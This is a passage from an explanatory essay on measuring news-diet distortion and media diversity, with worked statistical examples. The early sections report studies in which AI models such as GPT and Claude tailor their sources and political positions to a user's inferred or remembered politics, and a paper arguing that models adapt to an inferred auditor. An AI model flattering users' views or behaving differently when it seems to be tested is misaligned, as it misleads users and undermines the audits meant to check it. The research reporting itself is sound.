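These rates also depend on how many sources a model cites. The Claude models cited around seven of the ten articles, so a random choice would have included the false one in about 70% of answers. For the OpenAI models, which cited about three, it would have been 30%. Every model therefore avoided the false article to some extent, and the memory weakened this tendency in Opus. The note about distrust also said the user was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity, so Opus may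 have cited the article because it was relevant to that theory. An answer could also cite the article without endorsing it.

Hagar used an open research system, not a commercial product. A real assistant can also write a different search query for each user, which this experiment ruled out by holding the search results fixed. The total effect of memory in daily use could be larger or smaller than the experiment found.

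### Different positions for different users

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) examined the positions assistants take instead of their sources. Timoneda randomly varied the simulated user's politics across 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user, Grok agreed only with conservatives, and Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user.

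A system can pick up a user's politics from a label or from an opinion the user expresses. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied these separately and found that their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. An assistant's memory may hold both, so adding up results from separate tests would overstate how much the assistant adapts.

Measures of position and citation can both miss differences in which facts two accounts of an event include. Two neutral answers about a protest may cite the same Reuters article, but one may mention the injured police officers and the other the injured protesters.

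### Comparing answers claim by claim

Detecting that difference requires a list of what an answer could have included. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) took a step in this direction by comparing which concepts several search systems covered for the same query, such as the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton. A full measurement could work like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of recent events and write questions about them. Include some questions in the words of real people with opposing views.
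2. Create simulated users who differ in one remembered fact, plus one user with no memory and one with an irrelevant memory.
3. Ask every question many times for each user, starting a new conversation each time.
4. List the main claims about each event, using official records and reports from varied outlets, before reading any answers.
5. Split each answer into separate claims and match them to the list.
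6. For each claim, compare how often it appears in the answers to different users. Record claims that are not on the list separately and check whether they are true.

The repetitions matter because an assistant rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose the list has ten claims and each answer includes six of them at random. Two answers to the *same* user would then share, on average, 44% of the claims that appear in either one. The overlap between answers to different users would have to be lower than that to indicate personalisation.

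Answers given to a user without a memory are not a neutral reference either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models may adapt to whoever they infer is asking, much as people give different answers to different interviewers. If a question reads like a standard political test, a model may infer that a researcher is asking. The results should also include refusals, as they do in Timoneda's study. If an assistant refuses to answer most people in one political group, comparing only completed answers leaves out the largest difference between the groups.

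### Where the classifier's own bias enters

A language model would have to do most of the matching, since twenty events, ten users and ten repetitions already produce 2,000 answers. Let s be the share of claims present in an answer that the model detects, and f the share of absent claims that it wrongly reports as present. If both are the same for all users, then

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

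With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true difference of 40 percentage points would appear as 32. Errors of this kind make personalisation look smaller than it is, but cannot produce a difference where none exists.

A classifier that makes more errors on one group's answers than on another's can create a difference where none exists. Suppose a claim appears in 60% of answers to Democrats and 60% of answers to Republicans, but the assistant words it differently for Republicans, so the classifier detects 90% of the cases among Democrats and only 70% among Republicans. If the classifier also wrongly detects the claim in 10% of the answers that lack it, the measured rates are 58% and 46%, a false difference of 12 points. This is a realistic danger because an assistant that adapts to its users probably also adapts its vocabulary.

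An analyst can correct such errors by having people check a random sample of answers from each group. If they find the claim 14 percentage points more often than the classifier does in the Republican sample, the analyst adds 14 points to the classifier's 46% and gets 60%. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) develops this kind of correction for large sets of comparisons, using questions about political candidates as its example. With 100 checked answers in the example here, the correction would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so people would need to spend many hours checking answers to detect small differences.

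Timoneda used two AI judges from different developers and compared their scores with human coding. A second judge helps when the two make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may make some of the same ones. No judge can correct the list itself. If every outlet used to make the list overlooked something, an answer that also leaves it out would get a perfect score.

### More alike or further apart

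*AI Epistemic Risks*, a review by Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), covers evidence on how AI might harm people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. It identifies three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, leaving one's thinking to AI, and feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output. The review treats it as established that these loops make information more uniform, but says only that they "may potentially" lead to fragmentation.

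The citation data contain some of both, though they do not test the feedback loops. Yang compared the outlets that different models cited using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models cite outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they have no outlet in common. The similarity was 0.82 to 0.99 between models from the same company and 0.11 to 0.58 between models from different companies. Two people who use the same assistant may draw on many of the same outlets, while someone who uses a competitor's assistant may draw on different ones.

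How much an assistant's memory makes real users' answers differ is still unknown. Hagar's experiment shows that one sentence can change the sources, but it does not show what assistants remember about people or how often that affects the news they get. Volunteers could donate their chat histories and let researchers ask the same assistant the same questions with its memory switched off. Those answers would give each volunteer their own reference, as the chronological feed did on Twitter, provided the researchers asked before the news changed.

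## One reader, several references: why the choice decides the result

Most of the studies described so far compared information diets with a single reference. Comparing the same diets with several references shows how much a score depends on which reference the researcher chose.

The invented example below has two readers and three references. The four topics cover everything the readers read.

| | Politics | Sport | Entertainment | Health |
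|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A** | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Reader B** | 15% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| A newspaper | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| The platform's average user | 15% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The JS divergences between readers and references are:

| Reference | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Average user | 0.211 | 0 |
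| Equal shares | 0.103 | 0.064 |

B's diet is almost five times as distorted as A's when compared with the newspaper, but when compared with the average user, B's has no distortion and A's has a lot. B's diet is also closer to equal shares than A's.

The references also lead to different advice. B would have to read more politics and less entertainment to match the newspaper, but would not have to change anything to match the average user. Only the comparison with equal shares suggests that the readers neglect health, because health makes up the same 10% of both readers' diets, the newspaper and the average user's diet.

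Blending the newspaper and the average user into one reference still requires a choice, because the proportions decide which reader is closer to it. The two readers tie when the newspaper makes up about 72% of the blend. A is closer when the newspaper's share is higher and B is closer when it is lower, so even a half-and-half blend, which sounds neutral, favours B.

Researchers sometimes choose a reference without saying so. Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues (2020), in *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, reviewed 206 articles and found that many seemed to assume that more diversity is always better. This amounts to treating equal shares as the ideal. With n categories, a diet's KL divergence from equal shares is log₂ n − H, where log₂ n is the maximum entropy and H is the diet's own. It is 0.43 bits for A and 0.26 for B. According to a review cited by Wang and colleagues, researchers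 disagree about whether echo chambers exist because they define and measure them differently.

### Nobody has a list of all events

To test directly whether a diet reflects the world, a researcher would need a list of everything that happened. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (Chen, Bruno and Roth, 2023) quotes an earlier description of the full set of potential news stories as "unknowable and unidentifiable".

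Events have no natural unit, so better record-keeping would not solve this problem. Suppose a town has one burglary and one council meeting in a day. Politics makes up half of the day's events if the researcher counts the meeting as one event, but 92% if the researcher instead counts each of the council's twelve votes.

Researchers therefore often study narrow fields in which a complete list exists. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how the political scientist Tim Groeling examined which presidential approval polls American television networks reported and which they withheld. According to *News as selection bias*, a blog post about a book on opinion polls, journalists are more likely to report polls that show larger changes and to present them as news of a change, even when all the changes are within the margin of error.

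*Partisan Bias in Message Selection* gives each party press release from an election campaign a newsworthiness score from 0 to 5, with points for features such as a powerful sender or an attack on a rival. An analyst can then check whether a newspaper prefers one party's releases to equally newsworthy ones from another.

These studies can identify what journalists left out, but their results may not apply to other subjects. Chen and colleagues compared sentences from 65 outlets in 2020 that mentioned the same two people or institutions. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differed greatly in how they wrote about the US House and Senate, but hardly at all in how they wrote about Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Comparing outlets also shows only that they differ, not which side is biased, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

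### Using the media as a reference

A newspaper's contents are much easier to count than the world's events, but they also reflect the editors' choices. Suppose the newspaper in the example closes its health desk and fills the space with politics. Its mix becomes 55% politics, 25% sport, 20% entertainment and no health. Reader A's distortion rises from 0.022 to 0.065, even though A's reading hasn't changed.

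In *Making News That's Better for Democracy*, Kalmoe argues that scholars should stop uncritically recommending mainstream American news because its model is broken. This is a good reason not to call a newspaper's mix balanced, but the newspaper is still a legitimate reference for the narrower question of how a person's reading differs from what its editors chose.

Event databases can have the same weakness. Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer (2019), in *Selection Bias in News Coverage*, used events from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They showed that methods like those that recommend products can predict an outlet's coverage. But GDELT can't include an event that no outlet reported, so a subject that the whole press ignores is absent from both the coverage and the reference.

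Another problem is that many outlets publish the same story. Suppose an archive contains 100 articles. Forty are copies of one news agency report about a football match, and the other 60 each cover a different story, ten of them about sport. Sport makes up 50% of the articles but only 18% of the stories (11 out of 61).

Grouping articles into stories, as RADio's Fragmentation score does, removes the copies but also any information about how many people they reached. The media scholar Denis McQuail distinguished content "as sent" from content "as received", the second of which accounts for audience size. If each copy of the football report has 1,000 readers and every other article has 10,000, sport makes up 22% of what people received. The share of stories is a better reference for what journalists produced, and the audience-weighted share for what the public read.

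### When the average diet is distorted

Reader B scores 0 against the average user because their diets are the same. But if the platform's ranking favours entertainment, B's score may only show that the ranking affects B as much as everyone else. If the platform removed all health news, everyone's diet would become narrower, but each user's distance from the average might hardly change.

The result also depends on which group of people is averaged. *Measuring the news and its impact on democracy* (Watts, Rothschild and Mobius, 2021) reports that news took up about 14% of the time Americans spent watching television or using computers and mobile devices, and about 20% for those aged 55 and over. Someone who spends 20% of their media time on news is therefore well above the national average but close to the average for older Americans.

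An average diet can also be one that nobody has. If half of a platform's users read only politics and the other half only entertainment, the average diet is an even split. Every user's JS divergence from it is 0.31, and no user has the diet that would score 0. Online news has a similar problem. Watts and colleagues estimate that three in four Americans spend less than 30 seconds a day reading it, and almost half read none, so a small group of heavy readers accounts for most of the average.

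### Merging and splitting categories

Merging categories can't create distortion when the reference is fixed, but equal shares change with the number of categories. If the analyst combines sport and entertainment into "leisure", each of the three remaining categories has a reference share of 33%.

| Categories | Reader A, distance from equal shares | Reader B, distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
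| Politics, sport, entertainment, health | 0.103 | 0.064 |
| Politics, leisure, health | 0.076 | 0.133 |

Reader B was closer to equal shares with four categories, but Reader A is closer with three, so the analyst has reversed the result by relabelling the topics.

Splitting a category can reveal a hidden difference. Suppose reader B's entertainment news is all about film, while the average user's is half film and half music. If the analyst separates the two, B's distance from the average user rises from 0 to 0.16. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the score. Few people would worry that a film fan misses music news, but the same calculation applies to someone who follows domestic politics and no foreign affairs.

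### Importance is a value judgement

Even a complete list of events in agreed categories would not show how much attention each event deserves, as the communication researcher Leticia Bode points out in Soroka's essay series *Measuring Media Accuracy* (2023). People rely on journalists to pick out the most important events, but what seems important depends on who they are and where they live.

In another of the essays, Amber Boydstun and Jill Laufer describe how thirteen American newspapers covered six policy issues from 1995 to 2014. They classified each article by its main angle. Only 16% of articles about smoking focused on health and safety, compared with 21% on economics. They say one might argue that accurate coverage should focus overwhelmingly on health, but that nobody can calculate the ideal mix. An investor in tobacco companies and a doctor would reasonably want different mixes.

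A formula can also contain a value judgement. *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (2023) estimates how inclined each news outlet is to report positive and adverse events, and treats an equal inclination as balanced. Suppose an outlet reports every recall of a dangerous medicine but only half of the successful drug trials. This index would count it as unbalanced, although many readers would want that priority.

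Such judgements are separate from questions of truth. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) quotes a 1973 definition of bias as "imbalance or inequality of coverage rather than as a departure from truth". People can therefore reject a standard of balance without getting any facts wrong.

### Rosengren and data from outside the media

In *International News* (1974), the Swedish media researcher Karl Erik Rosengren criticised most tests of Galtung and Ruge's theory of news for neglecting data from outside the media, which he had called for in 1970. Part of the theory holds that an event weak in one newsworthy quality must be stronger in another to become news. For example, a distant event would have to be larger than a nearby one.

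Readers can't tell from a newspaper's contents alone whether its editors require distant events to be larger than nearby ones. Suppose there are 400 events, with 100 small and 100 large ones nearby and the same numbers far away. The editors print everything except the small distant events, so all the distant events in the newspaper are large, compared with half of the nearby ones. The newspaper would look the same if no small distant events had happened.

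Rosengren tested Galtung and Ruge's theory on coverage of parliamentary elections, which appear in official records whether or not a foreign newspaper mentions them. He concluded that they had relied too heavily on psychology and also needed to consider economics and politics. His approach is still the best protection against mistaking what the media cover for what happens in the world. It can show which elections a newspaper ignored, but not how much space elections deserve compared with health or sport.

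### Reflective and open diversity

McQuail set out two standards for how much attention each group or opinion should get, proportionality and equality. In the work of the Dutch communication scholar Jan van Cuilenburg, proportionality is called **reflective diversity**, in which the media mirror the shares found in society, and equality is called **open diversity**, in which every position gets the same attention. The reflective and equal targets in RADio's Representation score correspond to these standards.

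van Hoof, Jacobi and colleagues (2014), in *Diverse politics, diverse news coverage?*, applied both to Dutch newspapers and television during seven election campaigns from 1994 to 2012. They sorted parties into four types: governing parties, other parties that had governed before, parties that had never governed, and new parties. They measured open diversity by converting entropy into the number of equally covered types that would produce it, with a maximum of four. For reflective diversity, they added up the differences between each type's share of the coverage and its share of seats in parliament before the election.

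The two standards gave opposite results. Open diversity was lowest in 1998, when governing parties received 91% of the attention, and rose steadily to 2.87 in 2012. But the total difference between parties' shares of attention and their shares of seats in parliament was 14.0 percentage points in 2003 and 54.2 in 2012. Coverage in 2012 was more diverse than in 2003 but much less representative of parliament. Van Hoof and colleagues conclude that, by the open standard, Dutch news served democracy better than in the 1990s. By the reflective standard, the best year was 1994, with a difference of 10.1 points.

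One reason for the large difference in 2012 is that the Socialist Party, which had never governed, did so well in the polls that journalists speculated about it leading the next government. The coverage might have looked more proportionate if it had been compared with the polls instead of seats. Loecherbach and her co-authors list market shares, polls and election results as possible benchmarks for a media system that mirrors society, so anyone measuring reflective diversity still has to decide what the media should reflect.

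The Dutch government once applied the idea directly. *A Coherent Media Policy* (1982), by the government advisory council WRR, explains that broadcasting associations received airtime according to how many members they had. This rule is clear, but it gives people who do not join an association no influence on the shares.

Open diversity avoids penalising small groups but exaggerates their size. A Dutch party can enter parliament with 0.67% of the vote. If ten parties received equal coverage, the smallest could get fifteen times its share of the vote. *Responsieve diversiteit* (2020) nevertheless calls reflective diversity obsolete and proposes that journalists represent all opinions equally while putting them into perspective for their audience. That could keep readers from mistaking a fringe view for a common one, but only if they learn how many people hold it.

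### A duty of proportionality

The legal scholar Jane Bambauer argues in *Sober and Self-Guided Newsgathering* (2024) that most harmful beliefs rest on reports that are true but unrepresentative. For example, a news outlet can accurately report deaths from Covid-19 vaccines, or children's deaths from Covid-19, and still leave its audience with an exaggerated idea of the risk.

Bambauer therefore argues that journalists have a duty of proportionality. When they decide whether and how to report a threat, they should consider how dangerous it is compared with other well-known threats. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, does not include this duty in its code of ethics, and Bambauer thinks the code even pushes journalists towards unusual stories. Competition makes the duty hard to follow, because an outlet that declines to alarm its audience may lose it to a more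 alarming competitor.

An anecdote in the chapter illustrates that a sense of proportion requires knowing about the ordinary cases as well as the alarming ones. Bambauer's grandmother, who inspected canned food for insect parts for the US Food and Drug Administration, happily ate canned beans because she had seen many more cans without insects than with them. Her granddaughter, who had heard only about the insects, dreaded every can.

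News outlets could supply the missing context by stating how common an event is, or by asking readers to guess first. Bambauer suggests quizzes on basic facts, such as what proportion of US residents are immigrants. This is better than matching the number of articles to the number of deaths, because it allows journalists to report rare events. But topic shares would not reflect the improvement. Two readers who each read ten articles about murder would have the same score, even if only one of them had also learned that the murder rate was falling.

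The duty also works best for dangers with a known frequency. It doesn't clearly determine how much space a court ruling or a corruption scandal should get.

### Checking coverage against unemployment and terrorism

Some research follows Rosengren's approach with much larger datasets. In an essay in the same series as Bode's, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien compare unemployment coverage on six American television networks with the official rate from 1999 to 2020. They used software to find every sentence about jobs or unemployment that also contained a word for rising or falling. For each month, they subtracted the number of sentences suggesting lower unemployment from the number suggesting higher. They then tested how closely this difference followed changes in the official rate.

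Coverage on CBS, ABC, NBC and CNN followed the unemployment rate more closely than coverage on Fox News and MSNBC. But on every network, changes in unemployment explained less than half of the variation in the signal. Soroka and Wlezien point out that some of the remaining variation must be measurement error, and that the coverage may reflect real features of the job market that a single rate leaves out.

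Soroka and Wlezien's method measures whether coverage moves with unemployment, not whether it is too gloomy or too plentiful. They adjusted all the networks' signals to the same average and variance before comparing them, so fifty extra sentences about rising unemployment every month would not change a network's score. The adjustment also removes differences in volume, including the gap between CNN and the broadcast networks, which had a tenth as much relevant coverage. Soroka and Wlezien say they cannot determine the right amount of coverage.

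In another essay, Kasper Welbers compares The Guardian's reporting with a database of terrorist attacks in 131 countries between 2006 and 2018. Each country's total coverage reflected its number of attacks fairly well. But the average attack in North America, Europe or Australia received much more coverage than the average attack elsewhere.

Both results can be true. Suppose one country has 1,000 attacks and 500 articles, while another has ten attacks and 100 articles. The first country gets five times as much coverage, so a reader could correctly conclude that it has more terrorism. But each attack in the second country gets twenty times as much coverage. Welbers also found that The Guardian was more likely to report attacks that were close to Britain or had many victims. The data can show how strong these preferences are, but not whether a British newspaper should have them.

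### What the practical remedies leave unsolved

An analyst can report several references side by side, as the table for readers A and B does. This makes the choice visible and stops a single number from looking objective. Readers can pick the reference that suits their purpose, but they may instead pick the one that makes their diet look best. Showing three value judgements does not establish which is right, and if all three references come from the media, they may all omit the same things.

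Scoring only subjects with good statistics reduces the problem of the missing list. Unemployment, causes of death and election results are suitable, but Soroka and Wlezien note that national security has no comparable measure. A score based only on health statistics would ignore 90% of what reader A reads. Official figures can also disagree, as the crime figures in Gerbner's research did. Even good unemployment statistics don't determine how much of a person's reading should be about unemployment.

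We can judge a reader's score by comparing it with the distance between two respectable references. In the Twitter study by Kulshrestha and colleagues, the New York Times and the Washington Post were only 0.012 apart on the four topics used here, with their shares scaled up to 100%. The Times and The Economist were 0.16 apart. Readers A and B, at 0.022 and 0.105 from the newspaper in the example, both fall between these two distances.

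The distance between two respected publications gives a small decimal score some meaning, but it depends on which publications the analyst considers respectable. The analyst also has to calculate it with the same categories as the reader's score. The Times and the Post were 0.07 apart across all 18 topics in the Twitter study, so comparing that number with a four-topic score would make the readers' diets look less distorted. The comparison also doesn't help if both publications neglect the same subject.

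Some problems stay constant when a reader's diet is measured over time with the same categories and method, but the world changes too. Suppose that during an election campaign, reader A's diet shifts to 70% politics, 15% sport, 5% entertainment and 10% health, while the newspaper shifts to 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. A's distortion rises from 0.022 to 0.064 compared with the newspaper's mix before the campaign, but falls to 0.011 compared with its current mix. The old mix is the better reference for judging whether A's habits have changed, and the current mix is better for judging whether A is following the news roughly as the editors present it.

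An analyst can also compare a reader's diet with their own earlier diet, which requires no outside reference. If reader A's diet became the same as reader B's, the divergence between A's old and new diets would be 0.211. That is a large change, but A would have moved away from the newspaper and now match the average user exactly, so an analyst could not tell from the number whether A's diet had improved.
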